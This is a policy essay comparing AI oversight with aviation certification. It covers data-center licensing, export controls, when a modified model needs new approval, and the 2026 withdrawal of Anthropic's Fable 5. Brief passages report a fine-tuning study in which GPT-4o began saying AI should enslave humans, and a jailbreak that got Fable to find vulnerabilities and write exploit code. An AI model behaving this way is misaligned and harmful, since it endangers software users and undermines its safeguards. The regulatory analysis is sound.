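Every model, whatever its use, needs chips housed in a building that someone operates. Microsoft's 2023 plan would license the data center's operator as well as the model's developer. In aviation, the factory, the airport and air traffic control each resemble a data center in some way, but there is no certificate for anything quite like one.

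### Microsoft's terms

To get a licence, an operator would have to meet technical standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety architecture and "potentially" compliance with export controls. Smith does not define safety architecture. Judging from the rest of the plan, it mainly means a design that lets the operator step in when an AI system misbehaves.

A licensed operator would have continuing duties. It would exchange information about attackers with the regulator and the developers whose models it hosts. In sensitive cases it would check who was using a model, although Smith left open which company should collect which customer data. It might also have to report any use of compute that looked like a large training run, so that the regulator could check whether the developer had a licence. It could also help enforce export controls on models as well as chips.

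The remaining duty is to provide a second safety brake for AI that controls critical infrastructure, in case the developer's built-in brake fails.

Smith did not want to reserve these licences for big cloud companies. A developer or a power company could build its own data center and qualify. But if a power company ran both the AI and the data center, the same managers would control both brakes, and the second would add much less protection. A regulator could require separate teams, or a brake that an outsider can operate.

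### A factory

A factory under a production certificate is the closest match for a data center that trains models. *Certified Safe* borrows from this certificate to deal with theft. The regulator would approve each site where a developer plans to train or store a model, either for one project or in advance up to a certain security level. The level depends on how capable an attacker the site can keep out. Salvador draws on a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, which has five levels:

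| Level | Attackers the site should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

When Heron, the fictional model, had to move to a more secure data center partway through training, it might have gone from level 3 to level 4 on this scale. Salvador would set similar requirements for anywhere else the developer keeps the weights, and for the passwords and code that give access to them.

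The FAA inspects a factory for a different purpose, which is to make sure that its aircraft match the approved design. Boeing also has secrets to protect, but somebody who steals a model's weights has a working model, while somebody who steals the drawings of a 737 still has to build one.

Ownership also differs. A manufacturer normally runs its own assembly line, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's data center. The cloud company is therefore more like a supplier. A production certificate requires the manufacturer to control its suppliers, which is a fair precedent for Smith's idea that developers should "know the cloud" they use, but not for customer checks or for stopping a system that is already running.

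### An airport

An airport, like a cloud company, hosts other companies' operations. To keep its certificate, an airport must maintain and inspect its runways, provide firefighters and plan for emergencies. The firefighting standard depends mainly on the length of the airliners that use the airport regularly, so an airport with daily 777s needs more equipment than one with only 737s. Similarly, the most capable model at a data center would determine the level of security required there.

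The Transportation Security Administration separately approves the airport's security programme, which controls who can reach the aircraft. The agency warns airports about threats too. These arrangements are good precedents for the physical security and threat sharing in Microsoft's licence. They also show that a host doesn't have to answer for everything its tenants do, since Denver's airport isn't expected to check whether Southwest has trained its pilots.

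A data center differs from an airport in two ways. Airport staff know that the aircraft at gate 12 is a 737 bound for Phoenix, while a cloud company may not know whether a customer is training a model or forecasting the weather. An airport also loses whatever control it has over an aircraft at takeoff, while a cloud company keeps whatever control it has over a model for as long as the model runs on its machines.

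### Air traffic control

In aviation, air traffic controllers do the monitoring and intervening. An airline files a flight plan before departure, much as a developer might have to announce a training run. Controllers then track the aircraft's identity and position and can tell the pilot to turn, climb or wait. The pilot must obey except in an emergency.

The FAA employs most American air traffic controllers. Microsoft would give part of the controller's job to private companies that sell computing power to the customers they watch. A controller has no financial reason to let a suspicious flight continue, but a cloud company could lose a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars by reporting a suspicious customer.

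Unlike a controller, a cloud company could also switch the system off, but that isn't always safe. If an AI system is balancing an electricity grid, a sudden shutdown might cause the blackout that the brake was meant to prevent. Just as controllers guide an aircraft in trouble to a runway, the second brake would need a tested way to hand the grid back to people. The data center's staff couldn't design that alone, and Smith expected them to work closely with the system's operator and its regulators.

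| Duty in Microsoft's licence | Factory | Airport | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and physical security | Inspection in advance, but for quality | Good match | Poor match |
| Sharing threat information | Poor match | Good match | Partial match |
| Checking customers | Poor match | Knows the airlines | Identifies each flight |
| Reporting large training runs | Poor match | Poor match | Flight plans |
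| A second brake | Poor match | Can close a runway | Can redirect an aircraft |
| Export controls | Poor match | Poor match | Poor match |

An airport is the best analogy for a cloud company's business, and air traffic control is the best one for what Microsoft wanted such a company to do for the regulator. The airport, air traffic control and factory analogies all leave out export controls, the condition Smith was least sure about and the one governments have used most.

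### Why regulators like compute

Besides being easy to measure, the compute used in training is something a regulator can verify and can estimate in advance, according to Salvador.

Training on Heron's scale would be hard to hide. Training the model would take 3 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and typically reaches about 40 percent of that in practice. In 90 days one chip would perform about 3 × 10^21 operations, so training Heron in that time would take roughly 100,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the developer would still need a very large electricity connection.

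Few companies can build such a site, and they depend on even fewer suppliers. Microsoft noted in February 2024 that one company supplied most AI chips. A regulator therefore has only a few companies to check first.

### Where the control weakens

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Suppose Heron has a trillion weights. Stored at 4 bits each, they take up 500 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100s. Heron would need 100,000 chips to train and eight to run. A service for millions of users would still need a large data center, but someone who had stolen the weights, or downloaded them after they were published, would not. Smith acknowledged that moving weights across borders was "trivial".

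A developer can also divide a training run among several sites. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centers in 2023. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. That run used less than a thousandth of 10^26 operations, and distance makes larger runs difficult because the chips must keep exchanging results. But if Heron's developer could rent 5,000 chips at each of 20 sites from different companies, no company would see an unusually large customer, and somebody would have to add up the companies' totals to detect the run.

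Better algorithms also shrink the run itself, and a developer might train abroad.

Even a cooperative cloud company has a limited view of its customers' work. It can measure electricity and network traffic, and it knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long. A regulator can use the number of chips and the rental time to calculate an upper limit on the number of operations, but not to tell what they were for, because a big simulation or a busy chatbot could use as many as training a model. The pattern of use may help, since training tends to keep all the chips busy day and night, while a chatbot's traffic falls when its users are asleep. However, a developer could disguise the pattern by mixing the two. Inspecting the customer's software would be more reliable, but it could reveal trade secrets to a cloud company that develops competing models.

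### The 2024 plan for customer checks

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule close to Smith's customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and quickly moving to others. Companies that had commented on an earlier notice said providers normally asked new customers for little more than an email address and a means of payment.

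Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have had to make the same checks. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*, an American provider would have had 30 days to end its relationship with a reseller if it knew, or should have known, that the reseller had not fixed its problems. The department could also have ordered providers to restrict accounts linked to a particular foreign person or country. Providers with good enough security practices could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks.

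The proposal would also have required a provider to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It would not have required a report when an American customer trained the same model.

The department didn't set a threshold for "large". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Secretary of Commerce would set the technical conditions later. Until then, President Biden's 2023 executive order defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data center capable of 10^20 operations a second. About 100,000 H100s at full speed would reach that rate. A cluster split between two cities would have fallen outside the definition. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that the department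 also asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption that a customer was training such a model.

Parts of the industry objected strongly. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm users who value their privacy. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the checks would be ineffective, put customers' data at risk and make American cloud companies less competitive. Some earlier commenters had said hackers were clever enough to get around identity checks.

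That last objection is much stronger for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker may need three servers for a week. A developer renting 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour would pay about $430 million, and a customer spending that much can't easily stay anonymous. The customer could still hide behind a front company, so the provider would have to find out its owner as well as its name.

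Comments closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in his first wave of executive orders after returning to office, according to Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. The training reports were based on that order, while the identity checks are based on an earlier one that Trump issued in January 2021.

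### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration came closest to licensing data centers in its last week. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, announced on 13 January 2025, would have extended export licensing for advanced AI chips to most of the world. It aimed to keep the technology from malicious actors while giving buyers access if they accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

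Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists, among the rule's changes, two standing authorisations that a data-center company could apply for. A Universal authorisation was for companies based in the United States or 18 close allies. It would have let them install chips in many countries without a licence for each shipment, if they kept at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in those 19 countries and no more than 7 percent in any other single country. A National authorisation would have covered one company's data centers in one country, up to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. The rule also put export controls on the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

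Like Microsoft's licence, these authorisations depended on the security of the operator's data centers. But they gave permission to receive chips, so an operator that already had enough chips could have carried on without an authorisation. Microsoft's plan also had no equivalent to the limits on quantity, which Smith publicly urged the new administration to remove in February 2025.

Most of the rule would have applied from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department began to withdraw it and told officials not to enforce it, while leaving older export controls in place (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). The department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

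At the same time, it issued narrower guidance that a company might need a licence to give access to advanced chips for training AI models if the models were for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and certain other countries. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that the guidance covered supplying chips to a data-center provider.

The promised replacement took much longer. The department sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

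### The rule of November 2026

Companies that could not import advanced chips could often rent them. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that a Chinese developer could therefore use chips in a third country even if shipping those chips to China required a licence.

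A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

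"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. At a realistic speed, those chips would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but they could run 95 copies of a model like Heron at once. The threshold therefore restricts training frontier models much more than using them.

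The rule also adds together "linked data centers", which are sites that share work over a network as if they were one. This addresses the weakness in Biden's single-site definition. A Chinese developer might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected companies, but would need more than 130 companies to assemble Heron's 100,000 chips.

A data center that was already serving such customers above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator also needs a licence if it later switches chips from permitted work to these customers. So operators will have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, which brings back some of the checks that the industry resisted in 2024.

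Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the government sees a risk that buyers there will pass chips on. It formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. The Commerce Department is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

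| | January 2024 proposal | January 2025 diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Cloud companies identify foreign customers and report large training runs | Licence for advanced chips in most countries, with standing authorisations for approved data-center companies | Licence for chips in data centers that serve companies from China and other listed countries |
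| Threshold | Commerce to decide, with 10^26 operations as the interim figure | Limits on where companies place their computing power, and 10^26 operations for weights | About 760 H100s |
| Status in December 2026 | Apparently never finalised | Never enforced, now mostly rescinded | In force, open for comment |

None of these measures would make an operator prove its competence before opening a data center in the United States. The November rule covers chips abroad, so it does not appear to apply to a site in Iowa whose chips never leave the country. Most of the licence Microsoft proposed has therefore not been adopted.

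### When a cloud company proposes to license clouds

Microsoft stood to gain from its own proposal. If developers of powerful models could use only licensed data centers, they would have fewer to choose from. The monitoring duties would also help Microsoft, because a cloud company that reports large training runs learns when its rivals are preparing new models.

The right to license its own facility does little for a developer that can only afford to rent. In February 2024 Microsoft addressed wider worries about competition with 11 "AI Access Principles". It promised to offer its cloud to developers of all sizes, let customers move their data to a competitor, and not use non-public information about developers' models to compete with them. Smith compared the principles to those Microsoft published for Windows in 2006, after more than 15 years of controversy and litigation. He recalled a federal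 trade commissioner telling him then that publishing them ten years earlier would probably have avoided many problems.

The promise about non-public information is the most relevant to a licence, but it is voluntary, and a developer would struggle to find out if Microsoft broke it. The rule for airports is stricter, because an airport that accepts federal grants must by law be open to airlines on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. A data-center licence could include the same condition.

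In the 2024 comments, many companies expected to lose business because of customer checks, which is some evidence that regulation doesn't simply suit the cloud industry. But the large American companies may gain from the November rule, because its new licensing requirement for the five countries has an exception for qualifying buyers with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. Microsoft could therefore find it easier than a Malaysian competitor to equip a data center in Malaysia.

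A regulator could adopt Microsoft's system without Microsoft's conflict of interest by doing the most sensitive work itself. Cloud companies would send the regulator their figures on chips and hours, and developers would describe their training runs to it directly. Government staff could then compare the two, so a cloud company would never need to see a rival's plans.

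## When does a changed model need a new approval?

An approved model rarely stays the same for long. Its developer may rewrite its instructions within days, and a customer may connect it to new tools without telling anyone. Airliners also change after approval, though more slowly, as their owners alter them over decades of service. The FAA sorts these alterations by their effect on safety and asks for more evidence when the effect is larger.

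### Aviation's ladder of change

eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines a minor change, the smallest kind, as one with "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Replacing a coat hook would normally qualify. The FAA can agree in advance on a method for approving minor changes, so the company doesn't have to submit data before each approval.

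Any other change is major. The applicant must supply data, show that the change and every area it affects meet the rules, and sign a statement to that effect. The holder of the type certificate can amend it or apply for a supplemental type certificate. Anyone else needs a supplemental certificate.

Aeronautical Engineers, Inc., a Florida company, holds a supplemental type certificate for converting used Boeing 737-800s into freighters, which involves cutting a large cargo door into the side of the fuselage. A supplemental certificate legally consists of the FAA's approval of the change together with the original type certificate, so the freighter's papers record both Boeing's design and the company's changes to it.

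An applicant needs a new type certificate when a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to repeat almost the whole investigation.

A separate rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which edition of the safety standards a changed aircraft must meet. By default, it is the edition in force when the company applies for the change. The company may use an older edition for areas the change doesn't affect, or where the newer one would be impractical or add little to safety. It may also use an older edition if the FAA finds that the change as a whole is not "significant". The older edition can't predate the standards in the original certificate.

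A change is automatically significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier ones, which stops a company from dividing a big redesign into small steps.

These exceptions can keep an old approval in use for decades. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 on a type certificate that the FAA first issued in 1967. Boeing had to meet newer standards for much of what it changed, but not for everything it kept. AI developers would have a similar reason to keep extending an old model's approval if a new model had to pass stricter tests.

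### Sorting the changes to an AI product

No regulator has sorted AI changes in this way. The classes below apply aviation's test of appreciable effect, with safety in place of airworthiness.

| Change after release | What it does | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Alters the weights | Major until tests show otherwise |
| New safeguard | Blocks or redirects some requests | Minor if it only adds protection, major if it replaces an approved filter |
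| New system prompt | Changes the model's standing instructions | Minor for tone and layout, major if it widens what the model may do |
| Longer memory | Lets the model use more of a conversation, or notes from earlier ones | Major if information carries over between tasks |
| Tool access | Lets the model look things up or take actions | Minor for a calculator, major for a tool that can send messages or run code |
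| Agent software | Lets the model plan, act, check the result and try again | Major, and sometimes close to a new design |

A new safeguard is hard to classify because it might have both good and bad effects. For example, a filter might stop more requests for malware but also block a doctor's question about a poison. In aviation, a manufacturer submits a design change for approval even when the change is meant to make the aircraft safer. An AI regulator would need a faster route, because a developer that discovers a dangerous gap in its filters should close it the same day. The developer could install the new filter immediately and send the regulator the test results afterwards.

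Changes to AI models are also generally harder to classify than changes to aircraft. An engineer who moves an airliner's galley can calculate the effect on balance before anyone touches the aircraft. A developer usually has to run tests to learn what a change to a model does, so deciding whether the change is minor may take nearly as much work as getting a major one approved.

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in ways that are hard to guess. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. The new model wrote insecure code, as they expected. But it also gave alarming answers about 20 percent of the time to unrelated questions that the researchers had selected, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to those questions. A reviewer who had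 classified this as a change to the model's programming, and tested only its programming, would have missed these answers.

Under a practical rule, the regulator could list changes that are always major, such as letting a model run code or spend money. For any other change, the developer would run a standard set of safety tests, agreed in advance, and treat the change as minor if the results stayed within set limits. This would resemble the FAA's advance agreement on minor changes, and the developer could run the tests as part of the quality system it uses for updates.

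The limits would have to be relative to the version the regulator approved. Suppose Heron, the fictional model, completes 0.4 in 1,000 harmful test tasks when it is approved, well below its limit of 1 in 1,000. Its developer then makes ten changes, each raising the rate by 10%, which puts Heron slightly over the limit at 1.04 in 1,000.

No single step would look like a problem. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 in 1,000, a developer would need to run about 4 million test tasks on each version. Comparing the tenth version with the approved one would take about 28,000 on each, which is still a lot of testing but could be automated. Aviation's practice of considering each change together with earlier ones is therefore even more useful for AI, where a developer might make ten changes in a month.

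### More ability from the same weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research project at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI, is good evidence that regulators shouldn't ignore changes that leave a model's weights alone. It repeatedly rewrote the software around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet while the weights stayed fixed. The first version of this software gave the model little more than a command line and a simple way to edit files. With that version, the model solved 20 percent of a sample of real programming problems from the SWE-bench benchmark.

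After 80 rounds of changes, the best version solved 50 percent. It had better tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, and it could try several solutions and choose among them. Some of this gain only brought it about level with agents people had already built. But a regulator who had tested the model with the first version would have seriously underestimated what the same weights could do.

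Changing a model's weights can affect its behavior much less than changing the software around them. Quantization can rewrite nearly the whole weights file and leave the model behaving almost as before. Fixes to the prompt template and related software made Moonshot's Kimi K2 far better at calling tools, without any training.

A model can also become more dangerous while its test score stays the same. Suppose the hospital's assistant makes a mistake in 1 draft out of 200, and a pharmacist can catch it. If the vendor gives the assistant a tool that sends instructions straight to patients, the error rate doesn't change, but nobody checks the instructions first. In aviation's terms, the pharmacist's check was an assumption behind the approval, so removing it would make the change significant, and the assistant would have to meet the current standards.

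The FAA has drawn a similar conclusion about its own use of AI in managing air traffic. Its *New ATM Requirement* (2024), a presentation to an advisory committee, proposes several routes to certification, including one for AI already approved in an earlier project. This route covers both retrained software and unchanged software that engineers want to use in another system. In either case, the team must assess what differs from the earlier use and may be able to reuse some of the old documents.

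Another route is for commercial AI that the agency alters for its own purposes. In this case, the team separates the new parts from the purchased ones, much as a supplemental type certificate separates a cargo door from the rest of a 737. The first version of the framework covered only uses with low safety risk.

### The EU's one-third rule

The European Union uses a simpler measure, based on training compute. Under the AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, has to document it and meet other duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when somebody who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider. In principle, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (risk that could affect the EU as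 a whole). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 200 billion weights would use 3 × 10^25 operations to learn from 25 trillion tokens. If an insurer fine-tuned this model on 10,000 claims letters of 1,000 tokens each, it would use 1.2 × 10^19 operations. The insurer would have to repeat this about 830,000 times to reach the threshold.

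| | Insurer's fine-tuning | The EU's line |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 8.3 trillion |
| Operations | 1.2 × 10^19 | 10^25 |
| Time on H100 chips | About 8 chip-hours | About 7 million chip-hours |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | About $17 | About $14 million |

If a company doesn't know how much compute the original developer used and can't estimate it, the line becomes one third of the relevant threshold in the Act or the guidelines. For the most capable models that threshold is 10^25 operations, so the line falls to about 3.3 × 10^24, which in this example is a third of what it would be if the company knew the original figure.

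A company whose modification exceeds the threshold mostly has to document that modification, including the new training data. This is a little like a supplemental type certificate, which covers the change and relies on the original approval for everything else. But if the original was one of the most capable models, the company also has heavier duties, such as assessing systemic risks and notifying the Commission.

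Under the guidelines, however, all later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, so the developer could add 10^25 operations without creating what the Commission considers a new model. It must still keep its documents up to date and, for the most capable models, continue assessing the risks. Aviation's rule on new type certificates, by contrast, applies to every applicant, including the original designer.

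The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)).

### Does compute track the risk of a change?

There are sensible reasons for the one-third rule. The European Commission wants to spare the many small companies that adapt existing models from providers' obligations, and says that modifiers will become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". Using a fraction instead of a fixed number also treats large and small models alike, because training on the same data takes more operations for a bigger model. And we can expect the original developer to anticipate small modifications in its own risk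 assessment, but not one that involves training on trillions of tokens.

Compute is a poor measure of risk, though, for the changes people make most often. The GPT-4o experiment needed only 6,000 examples, so it would have fallen far below the line. The Darwin Gödel Machine changed the agent software without training the model. A company could also train a model on trillions of tokens of harmless business records and exceed the line without making the model more dangerous.

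The rule is better at identifying who is responsible for a heavily altered model. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) cites a Cursor executive who said the base accounted for roughly a quarter of the compute used to make the final model. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the original, or nine times the EU's threshold. For Composer 2.5, which followed in May on the same base, Cursor's share of the compute was 85 percent, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), which puts Cursor's training at about 17 times the threshold.

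If the Commission counts compute the same way, Cursor would be the provider of both models in the EU. This seems right, since Moonshot could hardly have predicted what so much extra training would do. The base model's compute also counts towards the Act's main threshold of 10^25 operations. Composer 2 used four times as much compute as its base, so if Kimi K2.5 took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations, the total would exceed that threshold and the Act would presume that Composer 2 was among the most capable models.

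In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership. But customers had to discover the model's origin themselves. A supplemental type certificate would have disclosed it from the start, because it includes the original certificate. However, three quarters of the compute was new, so few of the tests on Kimi K2.5 would still provide much evidence about Composer 2, and an aviation regulator might well have asked for a new type certificate.

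A better rule for AI would keep the compute threshold and also cover changes that the threshold misses. A company that modified a model would need approval if it used more than one third of the original training compute, if the modified model failed the standard safety tests, or if the company gave the model a kind of tool on the regulator's list. An insurer that taught a model to write in its house style would still have to do almost nothing to comply.

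### "Learned" and "learning" AI

All of these rules assume that a product changes in distinct steps, so that someone can test each new version before releasing it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and then freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service and so doesn't fit that assumption.

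Flying for Living's *Static vs. Dynamic*, a newsletter article on the roadmap, describes a hypothetical learned system that monitors an engine for signs of wear. The system is trained on 10,000 hours of engine data and then frozen. Its developer can train an improved version on more data collected in flight, but that version has to go through safety assurance before it replaces the old one. The time needed for safety assurance limits how often the developer can update the system.

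The FAA is prepared to certify learned AI, starting with functions whose failure would do little harm. It expects its existing regulations to be adequate, because they require a system to do its job safely without specifying how to build it. Its detailed software guidance is less suitable, because it calls for tracing each part of a program back to a requirement, and nobody can do this for the individual weights in a neural network. The roadmap estimated that countries might agree on methods for the most safety-critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

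AI that keeps learning during a flight is a lower priority. The FAA expected it to remain at an early research stage for more than three years, past July 2027. Inspectors can't test every version of such a system, and it might gradually learn something inaccurate that makes it less safe. The FAA would have to judge the learning process instead, which it suggests may require new regulations, possibly with continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

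Most of today's AI models are learned systems in this sense, because using them doesn't change their weights. Memory makes the distinction less clear. Suppose the hospital's assistant keeps notes on its users, records that one doctor always deletes the warning about alcohol, and stops including it in that doctor's drafts. The weights haven't changed since approval, and no one has released an update, but the assistant now behaves differently because of what happened in service.

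The FAA's definition doesn't depend on whether the weights change, so a strict reading would put this assistant among the learning systems. Banning it for that reason would be excessive, since notes are much easier to control than weights. A person can read or delete the notes, or reset the assistant to its approved state. A regulator could approve the memory system with limits on what it may store, and have testers run the assistant both with months of accumulated notes and with none. In the hospital, the limit might be that no note can remove a safety warning.

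## Can a model be grounded after release?

Controls on changes and memory help only if the approved version was safe. Some flaws are found only after a product has passed its tests and reached the public. Aviation certificates remain useful then because holders must report defects and the FAA can order repairs or revoke the certificate. In June 2026 the U.S. government used a different kind of power to force Anthropic to shut down its two newest models.

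### What the FAA can do after approval

The holder of a type certificate must tell the FAA about any defect that has caused, or could cause, certain dangerous failures, such as a fire or interference with the flight controls. It must report the defect within 24 hours of determining that it qualifies, even if nobody was hurt.

The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive. Under the eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, the agency must find that a product has an unsafe condition and that others of the same type design are likely to have or develop it. The directive specifies inspections, repairs or operating limits, and anyone who flies without complying breaks the law on every flight. An owner can propose another way of making the aircraft safe, and the FAA may allow a flight to a workshop for the repair.

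Within a day of the Alaska Airlines panel blowout in January 2024, the FAA grounded about 171 Boeing 737 MAX 9s with the same kind of panel. Investigators later found that the factory had left out bolts, but at first nobody knew how many other aircraft lacked them. Airlines that had done nothing wrong lost the use of those aircraft for about three weeks.

An order against an airline or a pilot applies only to that certificate holder. Because the order rests on a claim that the holder is unfit, the holder gets a hearing. An emergency order takes effect immediately, but the holder still gets a hearing, which must finish within 30 days, according to the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*. Both sides can present evidence and cross-examine witnesses. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, either side may then be able to challenge the NTSB's decision in court.

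The faster review, of whether an emergency exists, has helped pilots less. Congress created it in 2000 after the FAA's long dispute with the airshow pilot Bob Hoover. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reports that judges had to accept the FAA's allegations as true, and that none of the 24 airmen who applied in the first six months won a stay.

The same distinction would be useful in AI. A regulator could suspend one hospital's access if that hospital misuses its assistant, but if the underlying model leaves blood thinners off patients' medication lists everywhere, the order has to cover every copy. The regulator wouldn't need to inspect the copies first, the way mechanics inspected the 737s, because all the copies have the same weights.

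A developer that serves a model from computers it controls can also withdraw it much faster than airlines can ground a fleet. It doesn't have to find thousands of owners or wait for anything to land. Cloud companies may host some of the copies, but the developer can tell them to stop too. (Nobody can do this once the weights are public.)

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

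Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, meaning a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On Friday, 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter requiring a licence before Anthropic could give either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. It cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from an adversary's military intelligence services, but *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, says it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

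The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted a general shutdown all along and knew that Anthropic could comply only that way. This is plausible, because an official had told Axios that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and because a jailbreak is no less dangerous when an American criminal uses it.

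David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public justification the next day. He said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Sacks was relaying conversations with people inside and outside government, and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

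Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, gives a different account. The company said the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called the matter a misunderstanding and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding.

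Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon on a repair. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. He also exempted foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic from the licence requirement for that model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

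The conditions of that decision went beyond the repair. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, specifies what the owner must fix and sets no terms for the manufacturer's next aircraft.

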